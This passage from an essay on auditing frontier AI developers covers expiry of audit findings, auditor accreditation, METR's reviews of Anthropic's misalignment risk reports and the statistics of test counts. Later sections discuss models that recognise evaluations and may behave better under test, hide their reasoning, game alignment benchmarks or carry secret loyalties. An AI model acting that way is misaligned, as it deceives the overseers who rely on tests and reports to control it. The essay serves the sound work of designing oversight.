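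Brundage and colleagues think that neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for AAL-3 and AAL-4, and they call for research and pilot audits. To see why, suppose a developer tells its auditor that it never trained its newest model on customers' emails, and that customers get exactly the version she tested. If everyone is honest, it may be enough for her to read the training records and interview the engineers. To rule out deception, she would have to establish that the records are complete, that no one ran further training on computers she hasn't seen, and that the weights on thousands of servers match her copy. Hardware attestation could eventually confirm that the weights match, but it is much harder to prove that there was no undisclosed training run.

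An auditor would need deep access to the company's secrets, including model internals and records of its safety decisions, as well as the use of its computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for them. If the company supplies that system, however, the auditor still has to trust the company.

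Several contributors to the proposal belong to organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR and AIUC, and would gain from more auditing. This is a reason to read their estimate of the need for audits with some caution, though they are frank about how far current methods fall short.

### Expiry, payment and accreditation

An audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that an insurer's document assistant cannot send data outside the company depends on which tools the assistant can use, so it should lapse the day the insurer connects an email account. A finding about how the directors approve new models could stay valid for years.

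Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. Different parts of an audit would thus expire at different times, which suits AI much better than a certificate with a fixed expiry date. But the company will usually be the first to know that an assumption has failed and has the least reason to announce it, so the automatic monitoring should report straight to the auditor.

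Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before working on related matters. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

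Every frontier developer could pay into a common fund, which an outside body would use to hire auditors and assign them to developers. The assignment probably matters more than the fund, because an auditor loses little by being strict with a company that has to pay her but cannot replace her. The EU already does something similar when the Commission picks the notified body and the provider pays.

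Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw accreditation for poor work. This would be a stronger check than AIUC's arrangement, in which the company that profits from certificates also accredits the auditors.

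Accreditation works best when everyone agrees on what a competent auditor does. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits that the science cannot yet support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers do not make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model that scores well on alignment benchmarks may only have learned to game them. Her objection is convincing for loss of control but applies much less to ordinary security, so an accreditation programme could start with security. A competent auditor could already establish, for example, whether a single employee can replace a production model.

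### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

METR published its review of the misalignment part on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They were therefore judging the company's account of its tests and monitoring, and could not confirm that it was accurate or complete. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared other materials as well as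 its drafts.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

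The reason for the low-risk finding matters more than the finding itself because it affects how long the finding holds. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the finding expires when a more capable model arrives, which at the current pace may be within months. If good safeguards had been the reason, the finding might have carried over to the next model. A reader who saw only the words "METR agrees that risk was low" would not know how soon the finding could expire.

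METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in the spring, when it reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response to the review.

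By November METR had much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and a lot of other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

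Wider access created a new problem because auditors could not publish all the evidence they saw. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

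Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Cotra fears this reliance on opaque judgement because other researchers cannot learn from it or correct it. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that some secrets are legitimate and that auditors exist to examine them on everyone else's behalf. That is a good argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding how an auditor reached a conclusion from the evidence. Listing the withheld evidence, as METR does, is a sensible minimum for any audit with redactions.

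### How independent is METR?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that the arrangement began in October for six METR staff. They have company hardware, a place to work, and access to nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact non-public information, as it did in November.

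In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks that METR might have to withdraw altogether by this standard. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

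METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, and a captured auditor would probably have been less critical. In ISO's terms, that is some evidence of impartiality. It does not show independence, because METR can work inside the company only as long as the company allows it. METR also lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority, so it can only publish a warning and hope that someone acts on it.

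Working with several developers may give an evaluator more freedom. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. If all four took part regularly, a company that suddenly refused METR access would attract attention.

### What testing can prove

An auditor with good access can test a model directly, but even perfect results give limited assurance. If the model passes all *n* independent tests, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, by the rule of thumb introduced earlier.

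| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To support the claim that a model fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, roughly five times as many as ElevenLabs's agents went through for their AIUC-1 certificate. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would have a 90 per cent chance of passing all of 1,000 tests. If the auditor finds one failure in *n* tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and she would need some 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

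Deciding whether each answer is a failure often takes more work than running the tests, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. At five minutes an answer, one person would need 2,500 hours to grade 30,000 answers, more than a year's work. An auditor can use another model as a judge, but then has to find out how often that model misses a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor writes 300 scenarios and makes 100 versions of each by changing names and wording. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the auditor has effectively run only 300 tests, not 30,000, and the bound is 1 in 100.

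Finally, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A hospital can roughly meet this assumption by testing a triage model on a random sample of its own patients' records. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent would sabotage its developer's research has no such sample, so she has to invent situations and hope that the agent would behave the same way in real ones.

### When a model suspects a test

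The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use has become harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects this could behave better than it otherwise would.

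Suppose an auditor runs 30,000 clean tests on such a model. If she throws out every test in which the model considered that it might be under evaluation, 1,200 remain, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. Even that bound may be too low. The institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows, so a model might suspect it is being tested without writing that down. The remaining 1,200 tests may also be unusual ones.

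The 96 per cent figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a well-behaved model might suspect a test and act as it would anyway. An auditor could investigate by making some tests more realistic and checking whether the model behaves worse as its suspicion falls. The clean results are weak evidence of good behaviour if it does, and somewhat stronger evidence if it doesn't, although even the most realistic test may not be realistic enough.

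A model's ability to recognise tests is also much less of a problem for ordinary mistakes. A triage model that misses urgent cases among patients who need an interpreter will miss them in a test too. Test recognition matters most for deliberate misbehaviour, including a secret loyalty that an attacker has trained into a model. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own risk assessment that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

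An auditor with the right access could review records of real use, such as a random sample of what a model did for the company's own engineers over the previous month. That work would contain fewer signs of being a test. The records would still have gaps, because the most dangerous opportunities for misbehavior may never have come up that month. Even so, reviewing them seems a better use of an auditor's time than running another 10,000 artificial scenarios.

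### Who might require or license auditors

Few frontier developers would have to stop anything because an auditor told them to. A June 2026 US government order covers government access to AI models, but the access is voluntary. The objection to METR's position applies here too, because a developer with something to hide can refuse. Voluntary access can still help a government learn how to test models, and a government that has never tested them is unlikely to write good compulsory rules.

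A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

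In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the draft was stronger than the rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would have displaced so much state law, he does not consider it clearly better than passing nothing. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model, and that some of its language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous ones. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and the company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

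The high bar looks like the bigger fault given what auditors produce. METR's October review concluded that the risk was probably low and that the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. That conclusion could not prove an imminent catastrophe in court, but it might be a very good reason to delay a more capable model until the developer had better evidence. To make use of audits, a law would have to let the government act when evidence of safety is inadequate, at least for the most capable models.

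The lack of a licence for auditors is easier to defend for now, because a licensing exam would have to test methods that researchers have not settled, and it might shut out new auditors when there are already too few. Even without an exam, a law could require auditors to disclose who pays them, forbid them to audit companies they have recently advised, and let a public body ban those who write their conclusions in advance. Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, which would give developers a commercial reason to give auditors access without waiting for Congress to act.
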